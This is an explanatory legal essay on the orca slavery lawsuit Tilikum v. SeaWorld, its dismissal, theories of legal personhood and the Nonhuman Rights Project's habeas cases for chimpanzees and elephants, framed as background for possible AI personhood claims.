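# Tilikum v. SeaWorld (2012) as a precedent for AI personhood claims

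## The lawsuit and the law it relied on

*Tilikum v. SeaWorld* was a lawsuit in a United States federal court in which the plaintiffs were five orcas. Their lawyers argued that the SeaWorld marine parks held them as slaves, in breach of the Thirteenth Amendment. That amendment, added to the US Constitution in 1865, bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. Nobody had asked a court to apply it to animals before. A judge in San Diego dismissed the case in February 2012, less than four months after it began. PETA's *'Tilikum v. SeaWorld' Case Summary* lists an article on the constitutional rights of advanced robots among the many legal articles that cite the case.

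People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights organization, brought the suit with five individuals. Ric O'Barry was a former dolphin trainer who had campaigned for decades to free captive dolphins and whales. Ingrid Visser studied orcas in New Zealand, and Howard Garrett had co-founded the Orca Network, an advocacy group in Washington State. Samantha Berg and Carol Ray were former trainers at SeaWorld Orlando. The defendants were SeaWorld Parks & Entertainment, Inc. and its subsidiary SeaWorld, LLC.

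The court stamped PETA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2011) as filed on 25 October 2011. Some sources give 26 October, because the lawyers dated their signature that day and a PETA press release (2011) issued the same day said the suit was filed "today". The plaintiffs asked the court to declare the orcas' captivity unconstitutional, order SeaWorld to release them, and appoint a legal guardian to move each orca to a suitable habitat. They sought no money except legal fees.

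### What the plaintiffs alleged

The complaint contains a short life history of each orca:

| Orca | Capture | Route to SeaWorld | Park in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilikum | Iceland, 1983, aged two | Bought in 1992 from Sealand of the Pacific, Canada | Orlando |
| Katina | Iceland, 1978, aged two | Bought in 1979 | Orlando |
| Kasatka | Iceland, 1978, aged one | Bought in 1979 | San Diego |
| Corky | British Columbia, 1969, aged three | Came with SeaWorld's purchase of Marineland of the Pacific, California | San Diego |
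| Ulises | Iceland, 1980, aged three | Arrived in 1994 after 13 years in Spain | San Diego |

Later accounts get these origins wrong. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Jeffrey Miller correctly named the waters where the orcas were captured but wrote that SeaWorld itself had captured them, which the plaintiffs had not alleged of any of the five. PETA's case summary places all five in the Southern Resident Community, a population that lives off Washington State and southern British Columbia, which cannot be true of the four from Iceland. These details did not affect the ruling, but the complaint is a better source for them than either account.

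The figures about captivity are also allegations, and no court tested them because the case ended before SeaWorld had to answer them with evidence. PETA alleged that the Orlando tanks averaged 86 feet by 51, which the lawyers likened to a six-foot man living on half a volleyball court. The whole complex allegedly held 7 million gallons, while a wild pod swims through at least 45.3 billion gallons in a day. After Tilikum, who was nearly 23 feet long, drowned a trainer in February 2010, SeaWorld allegedly kept him alone for a year, often in a tank measuring 36 feet by 25.

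PETA's lawyers later explained the sources of some of these figures in *A Slave by Any Other Name Is Still a Slave* (Kerr, Bernstein and colleagues, 2013). They say they measured the tanks with the distance tool in Google Maps and took the figure for a pod's daily range from a 1992 report for a whale conservation charity. The article also shows a flaw in the complaint's most striking comparison. The complaint compared the mean lifespan in captivity, about 8.5 years, with maximum lifespans in the wild, "up to" 60 years for males and 90 for females. The article gives wild averages of about 31 and 46 years. If both sets of averages treat infant deaths alike, wild orcas live roughly four or five times as long as captive ones, not seven to ten times. (Judge Miller gave the wild maximum as 65 years, a number that is not in the complaint.) The five plaintiffs had outlived the captive average by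 two decades or more.

The lawyers argued from these facts that the captivity was slavery for eight reasons: SeaWorld held the orcas physically and psychologically captive and compelled them to serve; left them no escape and no alternative to performing; kept them from their homes and families; deprived them of natural behavior and of any say in how they lived; exploited their special vulnerabilities; subjected their will and instincts to its own; confined them in stressful and inadequate conditions; and bred them by artificial insemination and sperm collection. Judge Miller's restatement lists only seven, omitting the one about vulnerabilities. The items about family, habitat and breeding describe an animal taken from the wild. A claim for an AI system would have to rely on those about compelled service and a subjugated will, which could apply to anything that has a will.

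### Who can sue, and who is a person

A next friend is someone who sues on behalf of a party that cannot sue for itself, such as a child. PETA and the five individuals sued as next friends of the orcas, which, as Mouzourakis points out in *Tilikum's Splash*, made the orcas the actual plaintiffs. PETA therefore had to show that the orcas had a claim of their own. Showing that the captivity harmed PETA or the public would not have been enough.

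The plaintiffs also needed standing to sue in federal court, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. If a plaintiff lacks standing, the court has no subject-matter jurisdiction, the power to decide a given kind of case, and must dismiss the case however bad the facts are. Suffering alone is not enough, because some law must protect the plaintiff against it, and it was far from clear that any law gave an orca protection it could enforce.

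Both hurdles involve the legal concept of a person. In law, a natural person is a human being, while a legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties. Corporations, cities and ships have long counted as legal persons. The fact that orcas are not human therefore does not by itself settle whether they can be legal persons.

Lawyers disagree about what makes something a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) sets out the two leading accounts. Under the orthodox theory, which goes back to early twentieth-century jurists such as John Chipman Gray, any holder of a right or duty is a person. The holder's nature doesn't matter, so elephants or computers would be persons if a legal system gave them rights. But this theory is hard to reconcile with current law. Cruelty statutes protect animals' interests, and if protecting an interest is enough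 to confer a right, animals already have rights and should be persons, yet judges keep holding that they are not. If a right instead requires the capacity to make autonomous choices, infants have no rights, even though every court treats them as persons.

The philosopher of law Visa Kurki proposed the bundle theory to avoid this problem. It treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights, duties and powers, such as owning property, not being property, suing, making contracts and answering for a crime. None of these is necessary or sufficient on its own. An infant has many of them, while a dog has a few but not enough to be a person.

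On the orthodox view, winning a single enforceable right against enslavement would have made the orcas legal persons. On the bundle view, they would have gained only a small part of the bundle, perhaps the right not to be property and the standing to enforce it, and it would have remained unclear whether that was enough for personhood.

### A ban that names no victim

PETA's lawyers relied on the Thirteenth Amendment's words "Neither slavery nor involuntary servitude ... shall exist within the United States". Within days of the filing, the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Orcas and the Thirteenth Amendment* (2011) noted that this text, unlike many other constitutional guarantees, does not mention persons or citizens. It prohibits a condition. On the plaintiffs' reading, a court should therefore ask whether the master's conduct amounts to slavery, without first asking who or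 what the slave is.

To support this reading, the lawyers also pointed out that the Supreme Court had repeatedly said the amendment reaches beyond the African slavery that prompted it, and that courts had often extended constitutional principles to groups the framers never had in mind. For the second point they cited *Weems v. United States* (1910), in which the Supreme Court said that a principle, to remain vital, must be able to apply more widely than the wrong that gave rise to it.

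The idea came from Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard. In a lecture in 2000, as Kerr and colleagues recount, Tribe observed that much of the Constitution forbids conduct rather than granting rights. The First Amendment bars laws that restrict speech, so when a state tried to silence banks, it did not much matter whether banks "have" free speech. Tribe thought that the Thirteenth Amendment was the provision of this kind best suited to animals, and gave the example of a chimpanzee whom researchers had kept in a windowless concrete cell and repeatedly infected with HIV. Tribe added that judges of the day would probably not read the amendment that way.

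Kerr and colleagues give three reasons for building the case on the Thirteenth Amendment. Its text is not limited to humans. It binds private parties as well as the government, which mattered because SeaWorld is a company. And slavery, in its simplest legal terms, is the holding of legal persons as property, so the amendment directly concerns the legal boundary between persons and property, which they wanted to change.

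The last of these reasons undercuts the first. If slavery means holding a person as property, then the word "slavery" already implies a person, and the plaintiffs have to prove that an orca is a legal person. The textual argument succeeds only if slavery can be defined entirely by the master's conduct, and the eight-item list was an attempt at such a definition. Anyone who reused the argument for a machine would face the same difficulty. The amendment doesn't specify who the victims must be, but that helps only with a reader who already accepts that a nonhuman can be a slave.

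### Why not the animal welfare laws?

Federal statutes already covered the orcas. The Animal Welfare Act sets minimum standards for animals on exhibition, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act allows parks to display orcas if they hold permits and run education or conservation programs. Neither gave an orca the right to sue. On the Marine Mammal Protection Act there was already a ruling. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, a 2004 case in the name of the world's whales and dolphins, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the San Diego court held that the animals had no standing to sue under that act or the other federal environmental statutes in the case. Judge Miller raised that case at the hearing in February 2012. According to Mountain, in *Thoughts on the hearing in PETA's SeaWorld slavery lawsuit*, PETA's general counsel, Jeffrey Kerr, answered that it concerned only the statutes in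 question and left a constitutional claim open. (Mountain was writing for the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that would soon take its own animal cases to state courts.)

A welfare suit also could not have achieved what PETA wanted. Mouzourakis distinguishes advocates who accept that humans use animals but want less suffering from those who reject the use altogether. Better enforcement could at most have brought better tanks, but PETA wanted the orcas out of the tanks and wanted a court to question the animals' status as property. Mouzourakis thinks PETA's approach was a mistake and recommends that animal lawyers stay with welfare claims.

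A third possible route was to sue under the statutes that Congress has passed to enforce the Thirteenth Amendment. PETA probably avoided them because they use the word "person", according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog. Suing directly under the amendment avoided the word, and PETA argued that the amendment's ban is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect without further legislation. But a judge of the same San Diego court had written in 1997 that private parties could not be sued under the amendment alone, and no appeals court had settled the matter. The suit could therefore have failed on this ground before the court considered whether the amendment covered whales.

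Orcas were also a deliberate choice, because Kerr and colleagues wanted plaintiffs whom most people would agree can suffer from enslavement, and whose captivity a judge would recognize as enslavement. Many in the animal rights movement had expected the first suit of this kind to have chimpanzees as plaintiffs. In a statement that Common Dreams printed, Tribe guessed that PETA had picked orcas to show that people should not overlook an animal's capacity to suffer just because the animal looks unlike them.

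### The quarrel over the word "slavery"

Few lawyers expected the suit to succeed. David Favre, a law professor who favored a new legal category of "living property" for animals, predicted in the Associated Press' *PETA accuses SeaWorld of enslaving orcas* that the court would find no standing and never reach the merits. Tribe doubted that judges were ready for the suit, but called it "a perceptive glimpse into a future of greater compassion" and thought even a defeat would make people reflect. The legal news site Above the Law's *PETA's Animal Slavery Constitutional Test Case Is Just Stupid* (2011) objected to seeking "human" rights for animals that are not human.

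SeaWorld called the attempt to extend the amendment "baseless and in many ways offensive", and pointed to its standards of care and the regulations it already had to follow. In a statement from Project 21 (2011), a network of Black conservatives, the columnist Deroy Murdock also objected, saying the comparison insulted the hundreds of thousands of enslaved people buried across the South. Shelby Emmett, a spokeswoman for the group, said that slaveholders had defined her ancestors as property and that calling everything a civil rights movement dilutes that history. She added that PETA, like the plantation owners, seemed to think that humans are animals. But Nicholas Johnson, an African-American constitutional scholar at Fordham, told the Associated Press that although he understood why some Black people might feel insulted, he was more entertained than offended.

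Theodore Shaw, who argued for SeaWorld at the hearing, had led the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the civil rights law organization. According to Mountain, Shaw told the judge that PETA's arguments showed "a tone deafness that zeal cannot explain".

Kerr answered the objection by saying that slavery does not depend on the species of the slave any more than on race, gender or religion. He did not deny the history, but said the case was about the orcas "in their own right", whether or not they resemble humans. The complaint made the related legal argument that the Supreme Court had never confined the amendment to the slavery of the Civil War era. O'Connor's *The Case Forever Known as Tilikum v. SeaWorld* reproduces a statement in which Tribe said that taking offense overlooked what humans share with some other species, and that the Constitution's broad language is there for each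 generation to apply afresh.

These replies answer only part of the complaint against PETA. The plaintiffs could cite no decision that had applied the amendment to anything but human beings. Their precedents therefore show only that it protects more people than its drafters had in mind, which Project 21 had not disputed. The critics were also right that the case compared the orcas' treatment with slavery. Kerr and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, in a case without precedent, it had been "advantageous" to be able to compare the orcas' conditions implicitly with those of human chattel slavery.

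## Why the court dismissed the case

Judge Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Tilikum v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc.* on 8 February 2012, two days after the hearing. SeaWorld had argued that the court lacked jurisdiction or, alternatively, that the complaint, even if every fact in it was true, described nothing that the Thirteenth Amendment forbids. Miller dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, but he reached that conclusion by deciding what the amendment means.

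PETA cited no statute that allowed the orcas to sue, so they had standing only if the Thirteenth Amendment itself protected them. Judge Miller concluded that it protects only humans. Standing requires an injury that a court can remedy, and no decision under the amendment could remedy an orca's injury, so the court had no power to hear the case.

Mouzourakis objects that the remedy test depends only on whether the requested order would cure the harm, and an order releasing the orcas arguably would have. Whether the amendment covers orcas is a separate matter. Kerr and colleagues add that when jurisdiction and the merits depend on the same question, a court should accept jurisdiction and decide the merits. They seem to be right about the procedure. Miller ended the opinion by dismissing the case "with prejudice", which stops the plaintiffs from bringing it again, but a court without jurisdiction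 normally leaves that possibility open because it has no power to decide who should win. Mouzourakis thinks the orcas would have lost even under the correct procedure, because of a further rule that a plaintiff's interests must be among those the law aims to protect.

### Five reasons for leaving orcas out

Miller began with Webster's 1864 dictionary, which defined slavery as "the state of entire subjection of one person to the will of another". Kerr and colleagues answer with other dictionaries, including one from 1836 that defines a slave as "one deprived of freedom". But "one" in such a definition ordinarily means a person, and two older Webster's dictionaries that they cite use the word "person". Their better argument is that "person" has a wider legal sense than "human being", so the definition leaves open who qualifies. But Webster's recorded ordinary usage, in which a person was a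 human being. Kerr and colleagues also quote writers who called animals slaves, among them the naturalist Buffon and John Stuart Mill. These quotations show that this was a familiar figure of speech, but they don't establish a legal meaning.

Miller's best authority was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873). Butchers in New Orleans had challenged a Louisiana law that gave one company a monopoly on slaughterhouses. They argued, among other things, that the monopoly was a "servitude", a word that property lawyers also use for burdens on land, such as a neighbor's right of way. The justices replied that the word "involuntary", "which can only apply to human beings", proved that the Thirteenth Amendment meant personal servitude.

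The justices were distinguishing people from land, and nobody had asked them about animals. Kerr and colleagues say the remark is also biologically false, since orcas make waves together to knock seals off ice floes, and even their breathing is voluntary. This is a good objection if the justices were making a claim about which creatures have wills. But they were probably explaining how lawyers used a phrase, and orca behavior doesn't bear on that. Either way, a trial judge could hardly ignore the remark, since lower courts usually defer even to the Supreme Court's asides. A few lines earlier, the justices had also called the amendment a declaration of the personal freedom of "all the human race".

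Miller also argued that the amendment must be about persons because it makes an exception for the punishment of crime, and only persons can be convicted of crimes. The inference is weak. Kerr and colleagues note that small children can't be convicted of crimes, yet nobody may enslave them. Mouzourakis points out that prosecutors often charge corporations, so if the amendment protected whoever can be convicted, it would cover companies too.

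The best defense of Miller here is that the exception shows what kind of being the drafters had in mind and was never a test for each victim to pass. *United States v. Amy* (1859) supports him. In that case, an enslaved woman charged with stealing a letter from the mail argued that she was property, and so not a "person" under the criminal statute. Chief Justice Roger Taney, sitting as a trial judge in Virginia, held that a slave was both property and a person. Kerr and colleagues accuse Miller of repeating the reasoning of *Dred Scott*, the decision Taney had written two years earlier denying citizenship to Black Americans. *Amy* complicates that comparison, because even Taney thought that the law could punish slaves as persons. The amendment therefore freed people whom the law already treated as persons for some purposes, and no court had treated a whale that way. But *Amy* also shows that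 being property does not by itself rule out being a person, which helps PETA.

Miller's evidence from the Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 was weaker. Lincoln freed "all persons held as slaves" in the rebel states, and Miller emphasized "persons". Kerr and colleagues reply that Lincoln was describing one group of slaves, not defining slavery. The proclamation left out some 800,000 people enslaved in the border states, whom the amendment plainly covered, so the amendment can't be limited to the people the proclamation freed. The original Constitution, which the amendment changed, offers stronger evidence for Miller's reading than anything in the proclamation. It avoids the word "slave" and refers instead to "other Persons" in the clause on counting the population and a "Person held to Service or Labour" in the clause on fugitives.

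PETA's lawyers responded to this history by arguing that the meaning of the Constitution develops. They cited decisions on contraception, school segregation, sex discrimination and the rights of criminal suspects. Miller replied that those cases concerned open concepts such as "due process", "equal protection" and "cruel and unusual punishment", which change with society's norms. He wrote that the Thirteenth Amendment, by contrast, "targets a single issue".

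Kerr and colleagues object that the judge did not explain why the meanings of some constitutional words change while others stay fixed. Through most of the nineteenth century, they say, state courts took bans on cruel and unusual punishment to forbid only certain methods of punishment. The Supreme Court read the phrase more broadly in 1910, and in 1958 it tied the phrase to "evolving standards of decency". On this account, the phrase's meaning can change because judges allowed it to, and they could do the same for "slavery".

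Courts have already extended the Thirteenth Amendment to some extent. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress had only the enslavement of Black people in mind, but that the amendment forbids any other kind of slavery, "now or hereafter". In *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), the Court allowed Congress to use the amendment against private racial discrimination in the sale of housing. Judge Miller was therefore wrong to treat its scope as fixed. But the Court's examples in 1873 were Mexican peonage and Chinese coolie labor, and later extensions have also covered new practices and new groups of people. Miller could have accepted that the amendment's scope can expand and still have found no case that extended it beyond human beings.

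Kerr and colleagues offer four theories of constitutional change to get past that point. One separates the fixed meaning of a law from the things it applies to. Suppose Congress gives the largest state the largest share of a beer tax. The money goes to whichever state is largest now, even if Congress had a different state in mind when it passed the law. They argue that the Thirteenth Amendment similarly bans owning persons, and that who counts as a person can change. But a state's size can be measured, whereas legal personhood, as the same lawyers insist, is a status that the law confers, and Miller found no law that had conferred it on orcas.

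Kerr and colleagues also suggest that the framers might have freed animals too, had they known that animals think and grieve. Defenders of slavery had claimed that Africans lacked reason and deep feeling, and abolitionists won partly by refuting them. But it is hard to believe that the framers would have freed animals when the country depended on the labor of horses. People of the time did recognize animal suffering, and they responded with laws against cruelty. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals was founded in 1866, the year after the amendment.

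One of the two remaining theories holds that the victim's species, like the victim's race, was never essential to slavery. The other holds that the meaning of "slavery" is changing as people apply the word to animals. The first argument is better, but it has no obvious limit. Mouzourakis observes that a win for the orcas would have made it unconstitutional to use animals for food, clothing or research. A judge who foresaw that result had good reason to want a clearer legal basis than an amendment that doesn't mention animals.

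### "Humans" or "persons"?

Miller used two words for the class that the amendment protects. He concluded that it applies only to "humans", but when discussing the text he wrote that it applies to "persons, and not to non-persons such as orcas". In one sentence he combined them as "human beings, or persons". An orca was neither, so the outcome did not depend on which word he used.

Whether the Thirteenth Amendment protects humans or persons would matter to any nonhuman that had become a legal person. If it protects only humans, orcas would remain outside it even if a legislature declared them persons. If it protects persons, the orcas lost because of their legal status in 2012, and a change in that status would reopen the question. Kerr and colleagues call the opinion circular because Miller excluded orcas as non-persons without asking whether the law should treat them as persons. That criticism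 is fair only if the test was personhood, because an argument that excluded orcas for not being human might be mistaken but would not be circular.

Most of Miller's evidence fits both "person" and "human". The dictionary and the proclamation both use "person", and the argument from criminal punishment suits legal persons better than humans, because corporations can be convicted. Only the *Slaughter-House* remark is expressly about human beings. But if the amendment covers all legal persons, it covers corporations, which shareholders own. If slavery is simply the ownership of a legal person, as Kerr and colleagues argue at one point, every shareholder is then a slaveholder. To avoid that result, a court would have to add a condition, such as having a will that someone else can subdue, or limit the amendment to natural persons. Miller's final statements favor the second option. He called slavery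 and involuntary servitude "uniquely human activities" and closed his discussion of standing by saying that the amendment applies only to humans. This narrower reading better describes what he decided, although he gave little argument for choosing it over the broader one.

### Can an animal be a plaintiff at all?

Miller went further in a footnote, writing that although many laws protect animals, "only human beings have standing to bring such actions". He cited *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a ruling on the world's whales and dolphins by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bound his court.

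The Ninth Circuit decision that Judge Miller quoted, Cetacean Community v. Bush (2004), doesn't support him. In that case, the whales' self-appointed lawyer had sued over the Navy's use of sonar. The court considered whether the Constitution prevents an animal from being a plaintiff, and then whether any statute allowed these animals to sue. Miller quoted its observation that an animal obviously can't act as a plaintiff in the way a legally competent human can. He left out the next sentence, in which the judges saw no reason why the Constitution should stop Congress from authorizing suits in an animal's name, any more than it stops suits in the names of corporations, ships or infants. The whales lost only because Congress had passed no such statute. The court said that if Congress had wanted to let animals sue, it should have "said so plainly" (quoted in Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2025).

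Miller's footnote describes the statutes then in force almost correctly, and PETA had cited no statute to the contrary. But "only human beings" is too narrow, because the Endangered Species Act also lets corporations and government bodies sue. The footnote contradicts the case it cites if it is read as a claim about what the Constitution allows.

In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia named Naruto allegedly photographed himself with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. PETA later sued Slater for copyright infringement as the monkey's next friend. The Ninth Circuit judges in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) read the court's earlier whale case, *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), as settling that animals can have constitutional standing. They thought that decision was wrong and urged their colleagues to reconsider it, but they had to follow it. Naruto lost because the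 Copyright Act does not expressly allow animals to sue.

After *Naruto*, a judge in San Diego could hardly dismiss a suit like the orcas' because only humans have standing. The orcas alleged physical confinement and distress, an injury at least as concrete as a monkey's lost royalties. The judge would more likely accept jurisdiction and then rule that the Thirteenth Amendment gives orcas no claim, as Kerr and colleagues said Miller should have done if he was going to rule against them.

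In other respects *Naruto* made such a suit harder. The Ninth Circuit said that a next friend needs a significant relationship with the party it represents, and that PETA had alleged none with Naruto. The orcas' next friends, who included two former SeaWorld trainers, might have met that requirement. But the court also refused to recognize next friends for any animal unless Congress expressly authorizes them. It worried that an organization might use an animal to advance its own cause, and noted that Naruto was not a party to PETA's settlement with Slater. The court still held that the lack of a next friend did not destroy Naruto's own standing. Judge N. Randy Smith disagreed and would have dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

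The requirement that a law explicitly include animals is the larger obstacle. The judges applied it to statutes and court rules and did not discuss constitutional amendments. PETA based its case on the Thirteenth Amendment not specifying who its victims are. If a court extended the requirement to the Constitution, that omission would count against any animal.

### How much the ruling counts

Miller's ruling is only a persuasive precedent, so later courts may follow it if its reasoning convinces them, but they do not have to. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal district judge's decision does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a different case. An appeal could have produced a ruling that bound every federal trial court in nine western states, but Mouzourakis records that PETA let the deadline pass. No higher court has therefore reviewed Miller's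 reading of the amendment.

According to Kerr and colleagues, PETA expected a defeat to confirm what most people already believed about the Thirteenth Amendment and to have no significant effect on claims under other laws. Strictly, that is correct, since Miller did not rule on other laws and even remarked that animals have legal rights. But judges cite cases for more than their holdings. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused habeas corpus to a chimpanzee in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery*, and it listed *Tilikum* among decisions showing that the law had not treated animals as persons able to assert rights. The court did so even though the chimpanzee's lawyers had made no claim under the Thirteenth Amendment. *Tilikum* was one of several citations and probably did not change the result.

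### SeaWorld's orcas after the case

Kerr and colleagues also judged the suit by the attention it drew. They compared it with Susan B. Anthony's trial for voting in 1872, which she lost but which helped the campaign for women's suffrage. Conditions at SeaWorld later changed, though it is hard to say how much the suit contributed. The documentary *Blackfish* (2013), about Tilikum and the deaths of people who had been in the water with him, reached a far larger audience than the lawsuit, and attendance at SeaWorld's parks fell after its release. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a workplace safety order that kept trainers out of close contact with orcas during shows. In 2015 the California Coastal Commission approved larger tanks in San Diego on condition that SeaWorld stop breeding orcas there.

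In March 2016, SeaWorld and the Humane Society of the United States announced that SeaWorld would end orca breeding at all its parks and that the orcas it then held would be its last. That September, California passed a law that banned breeding captive orcas and using them for entertainment, but let SeaWorld keep the orcas it already had in the state and show them in educational presentations.

PETA had cited involuntary breeding as one reason for calling the orcas slaves. A company decision and an ordinary statute ended the breeding without any court declaring an orca a person. Neither measure freed an orca or gave one a right it could enforce. Tilikum died at the Orlando park in January 2017, and Kasatka died in San Diego that August.

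## The Nonhuman Rights Project's different route

A second animal rights group, the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights, took part in the orca case, hoping to keep PETA's defeat as narrow as possible. On 24 January 2012, Judge Miller let the Center appear as an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", which offers arguments without being a party, although PETA and SeaWorld had both objected. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Application for Leave to Appear* (2012) accepted the Center's written brief but did not let it speak at the hearing. Miller wrote that the brief explained the Center's position well enough and that a speech would probably be unhelpful or repeat the parties' arguments.

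The Center was the Nonhuman Rights Project under an earlier name. Its founder, the lawyer Steven Wise, had led the Animal Legal Defense Fund for a decade. In *Introduction to Animal Law Book*, Wise (2017) recalls incorporating the Center in 1996 to run a long litigation campaign. An article by Wise (2010) lists him as president of the Center and director of "its Nonhuman Rights Project". The Center took the project's name in 2012, so the old name appears in the court's papers and the new one in the group's press releases about the same brief.

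### Why Wise opposed PETA's suit

In its brief, summarized in *Judge welcomes NhRP amicus memorandum in Peta v. Seaworld* (Prosin, 2012), the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that federal courts should avoid a new constitutional question if they can decide a case on a narrower ground. One such ground is capacity to sue, which for an individual depends on the law of the individual's domicile, or permanent legal home. The group argued that the orcas were still domiciled where they were captured because their captors had removed them by force. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Orcas, Five Slaves or Five Persons?*, that meant the law of British Columbia for Corky and the law of Iceland for the other four. The group argued that Judge Miller should consider the slavery claim only if those laws allowed an orca to sue.

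Neither place was known to allow whales to sue, so this argument would probably have ended the case too. But a dismissal on that ground would have left open whether an orca could be a slave or a person. Miller instead dismissed the case based on the meaning of the Thirteenth Amendment, the outcome Wise had wanted to prevent.

In *On PETA's SeaWorld orca slavery lawsuit*, Wise agreed that the orcas were slaves in the ordinary sense of the word but thought no appeals judge of the time would read the Constitution that way. Students in Wise's classes had suggested using the Thirteenth Amendment every year for 21 years, and each time the class had decided against it after discussion. Wise also thought that a loss would create bad law where there had been none, and that some judges might confuse the suit with more serious work. Wise called the complaint sloppy because it twice confused judge-made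 law with the Supreme Court's reading of the amendment.

In an interview for WNYC's *What if PETA Wins its "Free Willy" Slavery Lawsuit?* (2011), Wise added that constitutional rights are the hardest kind to win and should come only after 20 or 30 years of successful litigation, because courts rarely reverse constitutional rulings. He cited *Roe v. Wade* as a ruling that had survived every attack. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

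The more serious disagreement was over personhood. After the dismissal, the Nonhuman Rights Project complained in *Judge dismisses PETA´s case against Seaworld* (2012) that PETA had thought it could win without proving that an orca is a legal person, and had even opposed the Project's argument that an orca is one. This criticism is largely fair. Kerr and colleagues later faulted Miller for not asking whether orcas should count as persons, but by arguing from the amendment's text they had invited a court to skip that question.

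### Habeas corpus for selected animals

Wise's alternative was habeas corpus, a court order requiring whoever holds a prisoner to justify the detention. The plan went back to 1987, when Wise began working on strategy with David Favre, the law professor who later predicted that the orcas would lose for lack of standing. They first thought standing was the main obstacle for animals but came to believe it was personhood.

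The Nonhuman Rights Project relied on the common law, which judges make case by case and can revise. A judge interpreting the word "person" in a statute or constitution will ask whether its drafters meant to include animals, and will find no sign that they did. Under the common law, Wise argued, the courts themselves had classified animals as things, and they have a duty to keep their own law in line with science and public morality.

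Wise's model was *Somerset v. Stewart*, decided in London in 1772. James Somerset, an enslaved man brought to England from Virginia, escaped, but slave-catchers chained him aboard a ship bound for the slave markets of Jamaica. His godparents asked for a writ of habeas corpus. Lord Mansfield issued the writ, heard the case and freed Somerset, though he could have refused on the ground that the writ was for persons and Somerset was property. To Wise, this showed that a court can hear a prisoner's case before settling whether the prisoner is a person.

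After studying the law of all fifty states, the group chose New York for its first cases. A habeas petition there leads to a quick hearing with few formalities, and others can apply on a prisoner's behalf, so the prisoner's own standing is not an obstacle. A group that loses can also try again before another judge, which was important because Wise expected both the lawyers and the judges to make mistakes in the early cases.

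The Nonhuman Rights Project first brought cases for chimpanzees, because scientists knew more about their minds than about those of any other species, and later for elephants. In 2011 its list of possible plaintiffs had also included orcas, dolphins and African grey parrots. PETA's complaint had concentrated on how SeaWorld treated the orcas, whereas the Nonhuman Rights Project relied on sworn statements from scientists about the animals' autonomy, their ability to choose how to live. For a case about seven chimpanzees in Michigan, it obtained statements from six experts, including Jane Goodall, according to its *Michigan Court of Appeals Hears Arguments in Support of Chimpanzees' Right to Liberty* (2025).

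| | PETA | Nonhuman Rights Project |
|---|---|---|
| Source of law | Thirteenth Amendment | Common law of habeas corpus |
| Court | Federal trial court | State courts, aiming for a state's highest court |
| Plaintiff | Five orcas, through next friends | The group itself, on behalf of chimpanzees or elephants |
| Evidence | Allegations about capture and captivity | Experts' statements about the animals' minds |
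| Remedy | A declaration of slavery, and release under a guardian | Transfer to a sanctuary |
| Cost of losing | A ruling that binds no other court | Rulings that can bind every court in a state |

### How the courts ruled

The group filed its first petitions in December 2013, for four chimpanzees in New York. One was Tommy, whose owner kept him in a cage upstate. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery* (2014), an appeals court ruled against Tommy, reasoning that a chimpanzee cannot hold legal rights because it cannot bear legal duties. A month later, another New York appeals court rejected the petition for a chimpanzee named Kiko, whom the group wanted moved to a sanctuary. The judges held that habeas corpus is for ending a detention, not for improving its conditions.

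The petition for Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees used in research at Stony Brook University, got further. In 2015 Justice Barbara Jaffe, a trial judge in Manhattan, ordered the university to justify holding them and heard arguments from both sides. She then ruled for the university because *Lavery* was binding, but she called the effort to win rights for chimpanzees understandable and said it might succeed someday.

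When the group filed again for Tommy and Kiko, a third appeals court ruled in 2017 that nothing important had changed since the first petitions, and added that no court had ever found that habeas corpus applied to an animal. In 2018 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to review that decision. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed but wrote separately that the lower courts had asked the wrong question. Wise's *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins* quotes Fahey as writing that the issue was whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, not whether it has the same rights and duties as a human being. Fahey did not answer that question, and his opinion set no precedent.

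Outside New York, two courts returned to the kind of reasoning Miller had used. In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. R.W. Commerford & Sons* (2019), a Connecticut appeals court held that three elephants owned by a traveling zoo had no standing because they were not legal persons and could not bear duties. In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled without dissent against five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. It held that the word "person" in the state's habeas statute excludes elephants, however intelligent they are, and that the five therefore had no standing. Wise had chosen the common law to avoid this kind of statutory interpretation.

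The group came closest to winning with Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had recognized herself in a mirror test. A trial judge heard three days of argument and expressed sympathy but followed the earlier rulings. In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022), the Court of Appeals rejected the petition five to two. The majority said that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and that such a large change should come from the legislature.

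Judges Jenny Rivera and Rowan Wilson dissented. Prall (2025) notes in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood* that they thought Happy had a right to liberty whether or not she was a legal person. Wise had always insisted that proving personhood was necessary. The only two judges on a state's highest court to vote for an animal's right to liberty did not require that proof, which suggests that the group had made its task harder than necessary. Prall argues that, on the bundle theory of personhood, basic rights should come first and personhood may follow.

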